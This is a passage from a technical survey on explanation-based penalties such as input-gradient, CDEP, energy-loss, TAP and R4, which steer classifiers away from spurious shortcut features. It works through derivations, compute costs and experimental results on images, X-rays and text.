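L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, which Ross and colleagues call "right answers", is the ordinary log loss. The second, "right reasons", takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, keeps only the entries inside the mask, and squares them. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. Examples without a mask have zeros in A and contribute only to the log loss, so the trainer can mark just some of the examples.

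The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant features but does not enlarge them on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues give two reasons for not enlarging them. First, many good models should have small gradients even on relevant features when an input is far from the decision boundary, since a slight change to a clearly written 7 shouldn't affect the answer. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be, whereas the target for irrelevant ones is zero.

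One reason to prefer a penalty to simulated edits is that it needs no procedure for changing the feature. It also works better than deletion when masks are imprecise, as hand-drawn masks often are. Deletion would remove any part of the core feature that the mask covers by mistake, whereas a penalty leaves those pixels in the image and only discourages the network from using them. Because the penalty only discourages this use, the network may keep some of its reliance on the shortcut.

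### One training step

A training step with the penalty goes as follows:

1. The network computes its class probabilities for a batch of examples.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the inputs. The software records this calculation.
3. The program applies the masks, squares what remains, and adds the result to the other loss terms.
4. A further backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the parameters, going back through both the original calculation and the recorded gradient calculation.
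5. The optimiser updates the parameters.

Differentiating a gradient in this way is called *double backpropagation*. For example, a network with one hidden unit might compute z = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), where x is a patch pixel. When the unit is active, the input gradient is w₁w₂ and the penalty is λ(w₁w₂)². The derivative of the penalty with respect to w₁ is 2λw₁w₂², so the penalty pushes w₁ towards zero. When the unit is inactive, the input gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the weights.

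The method doesn't need to build the full table of second derivatives, which would be enormous for an image. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the whole computation takes a few lines of code in a modern library.

Training with the penalty still takes more computation than ordinary training. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counts how often one step must apply a layer's weights, which takes most of the time in typical networks. For a network with L layers, the count is 2L − 1 without a penalty and 5L − 2 with a general gradient penalty. It drops to 4L − 1 if the penalty applies to the network's raw outputs and every hidden unit is of the max(0, ·) type used above. With 50 layers, the counts are 99, 248 and 199 respectively, so a step with a penalty takes roughly two to two and a half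 times as much computation.

Memory can be a tighter limit. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, report that gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for training. Using the method of Ross and colleagues, they could fit only 16 photographs of skin lesions in a batch.

### What the penalty measures with two classes

Ross and colleagues chose the summed log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows what the sum measures when there are two classes. A classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities, are called *logits*. Let z be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 0, and let p = σ(z) be the probability of class 1. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. Therefore

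∇ₓ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − p)∇ₓz − p∇ₓz = (1 − 2p)∇ₓz

and the penalty on a masked pixel d is λ₁(1 − 2p)²(∂z/∂x_d)². It measures how strongly the pixel moves the logit difference, multiplied by a factor that depends on the network's confidence. The table compares this factor, before squaring, with those for other quantities that a trainer might penalise.

| Probability of the predicted class | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of its logarithm | Gradient of the summed logarithms | Gradient of the logit difference |
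|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 |

The gradient of the predicted class's probability, or of its logarithm, shrinks as the network becomes confident. This seriously weakens the penalty, because a shortcut makes the network confident on nearly every training example. The gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes stays almost at full strength on those examples. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, though, summing was only slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone, and the two versions gave comparable results.

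In a related criticism, Fel and colleagues show that for a linear model with squared error, a penalty on the gradient of the *loss* vanishes whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if it uses only the shortcut. They attribute this penalty to Ross and colleagues, but the published formula differentiates a sum over all the classes rather than the loss, so the two-class factor approaches 1 on a confidently fitted example.

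The sum has the opposite weakness. Its factor is zero at the decision boundary, and at 60% confidence the squared factor is only 0.04. The penalty therefore hardly constrains the network on examples where a small change to the shortcut could flip the prediction. A network can also lower its penalty by becoming less confident without relying less on the shortcut, although the ordinary loss counteracts this. With more than two classes, the gradient of the sum is also zero when the network assigns every class the same probability.

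### Penalising the difference between the logits

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, developed a version for medical images with two classes, healthy and unhealthy. Let S be 1 on the pixels of the lesion, as marked by an expert, and 0 elsewhere. The loss for each image is

ordinary loss + λ ‖(1 − S) ⊙ ∇ₓ|z₁ − z₀|‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient of |z₁ − z₀| equals ∇ₓz or −∇ₓz, so this penalty has the constant factor in the last column of the table. It does not weaken near the decision boundary, and the network can't reduce it just by moving towards 50%.

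Simpson and colleagues also give a simpler formula that uses only the gradient of the unhealthy output. They introduced the difference between the two outputs because a pixel that raises both equally does not help the network tell the classes apart. Another reason to prefer the difference is that a penalty on the unhealthy output alone still lets a hospital tag change the diagnosis through its effect on the healthy output.

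The mask in GradMask covers everything outside the lesion, so the trainer has to know where the core feature is but not what the shortcut is. This is an advantage over the edits in the previous section. But the penalty also applies to any useful context around the lesion.

Simpson and colleagues tested the method on small training sets, where networks easily pick up irrelevant details. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive image above a random negative one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 runs.

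| Task | Training images | Without GradMask | With GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 128 | 0.809 ± 0.042 | 0.836 ± 0.017 |
| Pancreatic tumour | 128 | 0.776 ± 0.019 | 0.783 ± 0.018 |
| Brain tumour | 128 | 0.826 ± 0.026 | 0.798 ± 0.019 |
| Heart | 64 | 0.864 ± 0.032 | 0.877 ± 0.031 |

AUC fell on brain tumours, and the gains elsewhere are smaller than the variation between runs, though the paper reports the results as an improvement. None of these tasks contained a known shortcut, so they are a weak test of whether GradMask removes one.

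Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, provide a sharper test. The network has to tell whether a synthetic image contains one cross or two. In training, the answer is also indicated by which bottom corner contains a box, and in testing the corners are swapped. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0, meaning the network followed the box every time. Both GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and neither reached the best possible score. The paper's results on X-rays were less clear.

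### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues began with a task that a network can solve equally well with either of two rules. Each image is 5 by 5 pixels, and each pixel has one of four colours. In class 1, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned the corner rule every time.

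Masking the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set. The network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of intermediate penalty weights and numbers of masks.

Only 50 masked images were enough if some of them appeared in every batch. This condition probably matters because a random batch of 256 from about 20,000 images would contain fewer than one of the 50 on average, so many updates would involve no penalty.

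Masks can also reduce the amount of data needed. When the masks covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because the top row can hold three different colours in 24 ways, while the corners can match in only four.

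On Decoy MNIST, the penalty restored the accuracy achieved on plain digits. Ross and colleagues also tested it on Iris-Cancer, a dataset that combines measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours. Each of its 100 examples has 4 flower features and 30 tumour features, and either set helps predict the class. Ordinary training gave 92% test accuracy, which fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower features from the test data. With a penalty on the flower features, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

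Iris-Cancer also exposed a weakness in LIME. The drop in accuracy shows that the network depended on the flower features, and the input gradients were large on those features. But LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

These experiments show that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, but not that it is the best way to do so. In Iris-Cancer the irrelevant features are the same four columns in every example, so a trainer could delete them. The corner patches in Decoy MNIST are nearly as easy to remove. A penalty is more useful when the irrelevant region differs between images and deleting it would damage the image.

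### Finding another explanation without masks

Sometimes nobody knows which features are spurious. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure that generates its own masks:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and compute its input gradient for every training example.
2. In each example, mask the features whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the masked features.
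4. Add the features that the new network uses most to the mask, and repeat.

They often set c to 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the features. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. It yields a series of networks that fit the data for different reasons, and an expert then decides which reasons are sound.

On the coloured images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, which is the right result for a task with exactly two rules. On Iris-Cancer, later networks had lower training accuracy than the first but higher test accuracy, because they relied less on the flowers. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the accuracy achieved on plain digits, although by the last repetition some explanations highlighted the patch again. Results were less encouraging on messages from two newsgroups,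 one about atheism and one about Christianity, where the important words changed from one network to the next but test accuracy was unstable.

The procedure fails when the first network uses all the predictive features at once. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives an example with two features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone would separate the classes perfectly, but the first network learns a diagonal boundary that depends on both. The mask then covers both features, and the next network has no predictive feature left to use.

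Ross's solution is to train the networks together and penalise similarity between their input gradients. For gradients v and w, the measure is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

(v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The measure is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and almost 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. Of two networks trained this way, one learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one, each using a single feature.

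### Choosing the penalty weight

Developers normally choose settings such as the penalty weight λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but this favours too small a value if those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the ordinary loss and the penalty are about equal. On Decoy MNIST, this gave the highest test accuracy, and changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is much larger, the ordinary loss becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. The comparison between the loss and the penalty depends on when in training it is made, because the penalty is close to zero while the network still gives the classes similar probabilities.

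The weight matters most when the core feature is imperfect. For linear models, Fel and colleagues prove that any positive weight is enough if one of the models with the lowest training loss already ignores the shortcut. Otherwise, a finite weight leaves some reliance on it. Alavi's example with one shortcut, in which the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, shows how much. If the trainer adds λ times the square of the logit's gradient with respect to the shortcut, minimising the expected loss gives these weights:

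| λ | Weight of core feature | Weight of shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| 0.015 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.08 |

When λ is above about 0.015, the core feature determines every prediction, so accuracy stays at 90% even if the shortcut reverses. The shortcut's weight keeps shrinking as λ grows but never reaches zero, because a squared penalty reduces the input gradient less strongly as that gradient gets smaller. Fully randomising the shortcut brought this weight to exactly zero.

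No single value of λ works for every project. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, while Viviano and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 10. The right value depends partly on the scale of the inputs. If a program stores brightness as 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1, every input gradient becomes 255 times smaller and the squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested a related penalty that acts on a network's internal features, and searched weights from 0.1 to 10 million. The study reports that selecting the best model was a significant difficulty in its experiments.

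Poor tuning may explain why the penalty sometimes does harm. In the skin lesion photographs Rieger and colleagues used, about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases do. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.75 with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients made it harder for the network to learn relevant features. However, memory limits kept them from trying many settings, and a higher learning rate made the loss undefined.

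### Where masks come from and what they can mark

Making a mask for every image can be expensive, particularly if a doctor has to draw it. For the skin patches, Rieger and colleagues instead used a program that divides each photograph into regions and marks those whose colour differs greatly from skin. The program compares each region with typical white skin, so it would need adjusting for patients with other skin colours. As the coloured images showed, masks for a small share of the data may also be enough.

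Even a mask that takes no effort to make is useful only if the shortcut occupies particular input positions, such as a single word in the newsgroup data. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when single inputs mean little on their own, as with pixels or the numbers that represent a word inside a language model.

One way round this is to penalise a direction inside the network. Let h be the list of numbers that a layer passes on, let s(h) be the logit that the rest of the network computes from it, and let v be the direction in which h moves when the shortcut changes. The penalty is then

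λ (∇ₕs(h) · v)²

Fel and colleagues tried this and several similar penalties on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows either a waterbird on a water background or a landbird on a land background. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties on the network's last layer. The internal representation shifts as the network learns, so they re-estimated v every 100 steps by comparing images of 64 birds, each pasted onto both kinds of background. The method therefore still depends on edited images, but of only 64 birds rather than all 2,066 in the training set.

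## Supervising other kinds of explanation

Several later methods keep the form of Ross and colleagues' loss but replace the input gradient with a different explanation, each addressing some of the gradient's weaknesses. The input gradient treats each pixel separately and describes only the effect of very small changes, and penalising it requires double backpropagation. It can also be close to zero while the network's inner layers still respond to the shortcut.

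### Scoring a group of features

The skin lesion experiment described above comes from the paper in which Rieger and colleagues introduced a penalty called CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization). CDEP scores a whole group of features at once, such as all the pixels of a coloured patch. It splits the values in every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that comes from everything else. At the input, β holds the group's pixels and γ holds the rest.

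Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for common layers. A layer with weights W and biases b multiplies each part separately, then divides the bias in proportion to the size of the results:

β_new = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

A layer of max(0, ·) units gives

β_new = max(0, β) and γ_new = max(0, β + γ) − max(0, β)

The two parts always add up to the layer's output, so the final β is the group's share of the logits. The interaction between two groups is the combined group's score minus the two separate scores.

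The trainer lists the groups and sets a target score for each, which is zero for a feature the network should ignore. After converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, CDEP penalises the absolute difference between each score and its target.

CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, even though its scores come from a forward pass and so don't require double backpropagation. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither. CDEP also used the most memory. It takes less compute than the gradient penalty when the trainer freezes a network's early layers and trains only the last ones, as Rieger and colleagues did for the skin lesions.

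The table gives their results on that task. F1 combines the share of malignant predictions that are correct with the share of malignant lesions the network finds.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched photographs | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
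| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but only slightly better than discarding every training photograph with a patch. No malignant lesion in the data has a patch, so the results don't show whether the network would miss a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. Rieger and colleagues noticed another shortcut they had not penalised. By their rough count, 13% of malignant photographs and 5% of benign ones show a ruler or similar measure, and the networks used this cue both with and without CDEP.

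The rules for computing β can also give a patch a score of zero even though it changes a unit's output. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − p), where a comes from the lesion and p from the patch, and both equal 1. The unit's output is 1, and it would be 2 without the patch. But the patch's score is max(0, −1) = 0, so CDEP would not penalise it. The older penalty would, because the input gradient for p is −1.

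### Influence functions

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, object that input gradients assume a fixed model, although the purpose of the penalty is to change the model. They bring in influence functions, which estimate how the trained parameters would change if one training input were slightly different. For a small change δ to an input x, the standard estimate is

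change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ (∇_θ∇ₓ ℓ) δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The penalty multiplies influence functions by input gradients inside the mask, so it needs the same annotation as the gradient penalty. Shao and colleagues report that it corrects a classifier in considerably less training time.

For large networks, the estimate may be inaccurate. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) discusses evidence that such estimates poorly predict the effect of removing an example and retraining the network. It also finds that an example's influence fades as training continues. The penalty might still work with inaccurate estimates, since it also contains the input gradient, but their inaccuracy weakens the argument for adding them.

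### Activation maps and the energy loss

A class activation map comes from the network's last convolutional layer, which has a coarse grid of positions and many channels. Let U_c(p) be the activation of channel c at position p, and let w_kc be the weight that connects channel c to class k. The map for class k is

A_k(p) = Σ_c w_kc U_c(p)

A popular variant, Grad-CAM, estimates the weights from gradients and keeps only the positive values. These maps are less detailed than input gradients, but a trainer can penalise them without going back through the whole network.

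Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several kinds of attribution and four penalties. Their annotation was a rectangular box around each object, which is much cheaper to draw than an exact outline. They proposed the *energy loss*, which is −E, where

E = (sum of positive attributions inside the box) / (sum of all positive attributions)

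Multiplying the whole map by a constant leaves E unchanged, so a network cannot lower this loss by shrinking all its attributions, as it can with a penalty on squared gradients. E also doesn't depend on how the attributions are spread within the box. An older penalty, the L1 loss, rewards the network for filling the box evenly, including any background in the corners. However, the energy loss ignores negative attributions, so it doesn't penalize a network for using a land background as evidence against "waterbird".

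On PASCAL VOC, whose photographs can each contain several kinds of object, the energy loss gave the best combination of F1 and attribution inside the boxes. The best results came from B-cos networks, whose design provides an exact contribution for each pixel. One B-cos network had 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes and an F1 of 79.4%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 guided at the input had 55.8% inside the boxes and an F1 of 69.0%.

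Adding boxes to only 25 images, or 1% of the training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% made almost no difference to results with the energy loss but clearly worsened results with the L1 loss.

Changing the predictions was harder. Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a bird on its matching background, and drew boxes on 1% of the images. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss.

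### Tags that reappear in inner layers

In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024) put text tags in the corners of chest X-rays and trained networks with the gradient and influence penalties. In an 18-layer ResNet, the tags could still appear strongly in the activations of deeper layers. The input gradient adds up the effects along every path through the network, and these can cancel, so inner units can respond to the tag even when the gradient is small.

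Their method, TAP, penalises the activations themselves. Convolutional layers roughly preserve position, so the program can shrink the mask to the size of each layer's grid, after widening it slightly because units near the tag also receive some of its pixels. The penalty is

λ (1/L) Σ_l ‖M_l ⊙ A_l‖₁

where M_l is the resized mask for layer l, A_l is the sum of that layer's activations over all channels, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. In practice, TAP covers about four or five layers spread through a deep network. When a max(0, ·) unit's activation goes to zero, no gradient passes through it, so TAP also reduces the input gradient without computing it. This saves a lot of time and memory:

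| Penalty | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 steps/s, 4.4 GB | 38.5 steps/s, 2.5 GB | 11.6 steps/s, 4.4 GB |
| Input gradient | 2.6 steps/s, 9.7 GB | 12.5 steps/s, 3.2 GB | 3.0 steps/s, 9.2 GB |
| Influence function | 1.7 steps/s, 8.6 GB | 7.3 steps/s, 4.0 GB | out of memory |
| TAP | 11.8 steps/s, 4.4 GB | 36.7 steps/s, 2.5 GB | 12.0 steps/s, 4.5 GB |

In the training X-rays, the tag "ABC" marked healthy lungs and "XYZ" marked pneumonia. Swapping the tags in the test images showed that DenseNet-121 still depended on them when trained with the gradient penalty, as did VGG-16 when trained with the influence penalty. With TAP, all three networks performed almost as well as networks trained without tags, and swapping the tags had little effect. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, networks trained with either older penalty still depended on the tags, while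 TAP again largely prevented this.

In these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues chose the weight λ for every method using validation images with altered tags. A developer may be unable to do this, because it requires knowing how the shortcut will change. TAP also suppresses any useful content under the mask, and it would need adapting for networks whose inner layers don't preserve position.

They also tried generating masks instead of drawing them. They trained a teacher network on a small set of X-rays without tags, then used a program to mark the pixels that had little effect on its predictions. On pneumonia, masks from a teacher trained on 1% of the data worked nearly as well as masks from one trained on 10%, and the final networks outperformed both teachers. On the knee X-rays, only DenseNet-121 kept good accuracy with these masks, and it still depended somewhat on the tags. Random masks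 failed for two of the three networks on pneumonia, so the masks have to be better than chance.

### Gradients that stay small nearby

On Decoy MNIST, a network could satisfy a gradient penalty by making its output for a 7 flat at exactly the training shade of 80, yet respond strongly at shade 90. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, close this loophole by penalising the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the training image:

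ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂

Here m is the mask of irrelevant pixels, so the search changes only the patch. If the maximum is δ, moving the patch's pixels by a total distance of up to ε changes the output by at most δε, because the change is the slope added up along the path. To satisfy the penalty, the output must now be nearly flat across the whole neighbourhood, not just at a single shade.

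Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), and justify it by claiming that small gradients imply small second derivatives. That is false in general, since a function with tiny, rapid ripples can have small gradients but large second derivatives. Their bound still holds, because it is larger than δε.

Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for a large network, so the method, called R4, has three versions. The first tries random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst, and the second searches for a bad change by following gradients. Both can miss the true maximum. The third, the certified version, passes a range of values for each pixel through the network and calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient. As published, the formulas for the random and certified versions measure how much the gradient varies within the neighbourhood, not how large it is,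 so taken literally they would not penalise an output that rises steadily with the patch's shade.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The fourth column shows the best earlier method, by Heo and colleagues, which limits how much the output can change and adds the gradient penalty. In the second dataset, skin images have a coloured patch in the corners. In the last, positive film reviews start with "spielberg" and negative ones start with "jonah".

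| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Heo and colleagues | R4, random | R4, search | R4, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin images, added patch | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Skin lesions, real patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
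| Film reviews | 0.1% | 64.7% | not tested | 74.0% | 83.0% | not tested |

The certified version beat the best earlier method on all four image datasets, though by only 0.6 points on the real skin lesions, where the standard deviation between runs was 9.2. It is also hard to scale. Its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed, and its calculated ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks. Ghitu and colleagues used only the other two versions for a ResNet-18 and the language model BERT.

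Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough for R4 to work well. But in an experiment on how many masks each method needs, removing masks barely changed the accuracy of any method that relied on the usual penalty on large weights. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that in earlier work this weight penalty may have done more than the explanation penalty to stop networks using shortcuts. The certified version used no weight penalty on Decoy MNIST, and its accuracy there collapsed only when it had no masks at all.

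Errors in the masks mattered more than the number of masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they also penalised core features, while masks that were too small did little. This fits the finding of Rao and colleagues that oversized boxes are harmless with the energy loss. Their boxes mark the relevant area, so a larger box means a smaller penalised area. An annotator who is unsure about a pixel should therefore leave it unpenalised.

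### Comparing the maps for both classes

A network can also produce a convincing activation map for the correct class without changing how it makes predictions. Adding the same numbers to the weights of both classes changes both maps by the same amount, but it doesn't change the difference between the logits, which determines the prediction.

In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks whose saliency maps pointed to the edges of the image. Subtracting the map for the wrong class from the map for the right one highlighted more plausible regions, such as the area around the eyes in a face. They then tested three penalties that use both maps. The annotation is a human saliency map, made by having people mark important regions or by tracking their eyes.

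- The *difference* penalty compares the human map with the difference between the two class maps.
- The *per-class* penalty compares the correct class's map with the human map and the wrong class's map with its inverse.
- The *contrast* penalty compares the correct class's map with the human map and the wrong class's map with the inverse of the correct class's map.

The baseline in the next table already penalises the correct class's map. The figures are AUC, averaged over ten runs.

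| Task | Baseline | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| Fake or altered irises | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |

The difference and per-class penalties helped detect faces from image generators that were not in the training data. They did not help detect unfamiliar attacks on iris scanners, such as printed images or patterned contact lenses. Piland and colleagues count the contrast penalty's gain of 0.004 on the iris task as an improvement, but it is far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.09. All three penalties did slightly worse than the baseline on chest X-rays, where the test data resembled the training data. Removing the loophole evidently isn't enough to improve a model in general. People may also be worse at pointing out the useful parts of an iris than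 of a face.

### Consistent attributions without masks

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no human annotation. If a network recognises a dog by its head, it should still use the head in a flipped or rotated copy of the picture. Earlier methods trained networks to give matching gradient-based maps for the two pictures, but these can match even if the predictions depend on something other than what the maps highlight.

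Jiao and colleagues instead find the important regions by testing the network's output:

1. The program divides an image into 16 regions and starts from a black image.
2. It adds the region that most improves a score, which measures how well the visible regions support the prediction and how little support remains in the rest.
3. It repeats this until the visible regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7.
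4. It flips or otherwise transforms the image and penalises the network if the matching regions would not win at each step, or if together they fall short of 0.7.

The penalty applies only when the network classifies the original image correctly and confidently from a small area. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a measure of the overlap between the regions chosen before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for a vision transformer, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. Training and the overlap measurement use the same kind of search, so some improvement was to be expected.

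The effects on accuracy were smaller. For a ResNet-50, average accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points. For ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network, accuracy rose on stretched and shrunken images but fell slightly on cropped and rotated ones. The clearest gain was on ObjectNet, a dataset of objects in unusual poses and settings. A vision transformer reached 40.9% on it, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1% with the best earlier consistency method. Even when applied only once every 20 steps, the penalty doubled the training time, from 2.6 to 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet.

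A consistency penalty cannot replace a mask when the shortcut moves with the image. A network that always uses the water to recognise waterbirds will select the water before and after a flip, which satisfies the penalty. The blacked-out regions could also affect the predictions, as Jain and colleagues found for other networks.

### Preferences that are hard to express as edits

Mask-based penalties need no replacement content, and they let the trainer change which feature the network should rely on without making new images. Rao and colleagues used the same bird photographs to train a network to classify backgrounds as land or water, penalising attributions inside the boxes instead of outside them. With boxes on 1% of the images, the energy loss raised worst-group accuracy on this reversed task from 56.6% to 62.8%.

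CDEP can also penalise reliance on a feature that has no fixed location in the image. In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in testing. A single pixel shows the colour but not the shape, so they penalised the scores of single pixels but not of groups of pixels, which required no masks. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, but stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty. An accuracy of 31.0% is still poor for digit recognition, and converting the images to greyscale would have solved the problem completely. The same idea could apply to texture in photographs, which is much harder than colour to edit without disturbing the shape.

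For text, Rieger and colleagues made "she" appear only in positive film reviews and "he" only in negative ones. Training the model to assign these words zero importance raised accuracy on test reviews containing them from 64.2% to 78.0%. A program can find the words, and no one has to rewrite a sentence. Editing the reviews would also have been easy here, since swapping the two pronouns at random breaks their association with sentiment.

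A target score can also be chosen to increase a feature's importance. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to predict which defendants would reoffend. It wrongly labelled 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants who did not reoffend as likely to do so. Hiding race from the network barely changed these rates (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When they used CDEP to increase the importance of race and its interactions with other features, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, and overall accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.8%. Randomising race in the training data could not have produced this effect, since it would remove the same information as hiding race.

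## Why a zero gradient at the training points does not guarantee invariance

A penalty on the input gradient limits the slope of the network's output at each training image, whereas invariance requires the output to stay the same even when the shortcut changes a lot. These requirements are nearly the same for very small changes, and training on slightly altered inputs has almost the same effect as penalising the gradient. However, a network can have zero gradient at every training image and still respond strongly to larger changes in the shortcut.

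### Small noise acts as a gradient penalty

Suppose the trainer adds random noise ξ to the masked inputs of each example and keeps the label. The noise has mean zero and variance s², and it is independent from one input to the next. If it is small, the network's output is approximately

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_d ξ_d ∂f/∂x_d + ½ Σ_d Σ_e ξ_d ξ_e ∂²f/∂x_d∂x_e

where the sums run over the masked inputs. The next step is to put this into the squared loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ_d average to zero, as do products of two different ones, while ξ_d² averages to s². Apart from much smaller terms, this leaves

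E[(f(x + ξ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + s² Σ_d (∂f/∂x_d)² + s² (f(x) − y) Σ_d ∂²f/∂x_d²

The middle term is a gradient penalty inside the mask, with weight s². The last term depends on the curvature of f and vanishes when the network fits the label exactly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows that an exact fit to every label isn't necessary. For a sufficiently flexible network at the minimum of the loss, the output differs from the average label for that input only by an amount of order s², so the last term becomes negligible once averaged over the labels. Bishop credits the formula with both terms to earlier work by Webb. (Bishop's printed version halves the curvature term, which doesn't affect the argument.)

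Classifiers usually train with the log loss, for which Bishop derives a similar result. With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and p the probability of class 1. In these terms, small noise adds about

½ s² p(1 − p) Σ_d (∂z/∂x_d)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% confidence but 0.0099 at 99%, so small noise does little to penalize a classifier for using a shortcut that makes it confident. The corresponding factor in the penalty of Ross and colleagues, (1 − 2p)², is 0.96 at 99% confidence.

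Penalising slopes in chosen directions is older than Bishop's result. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1992) wanted a digit reader to ignore small shifts and rotations. Their program rotates an image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle. This gives a *tangent vector* v, the rate at which each pixel changes as the image turns. The training loss includes μ(∇ₓf · v)², which is zero if a tiny rotation leaves the output unchanged.

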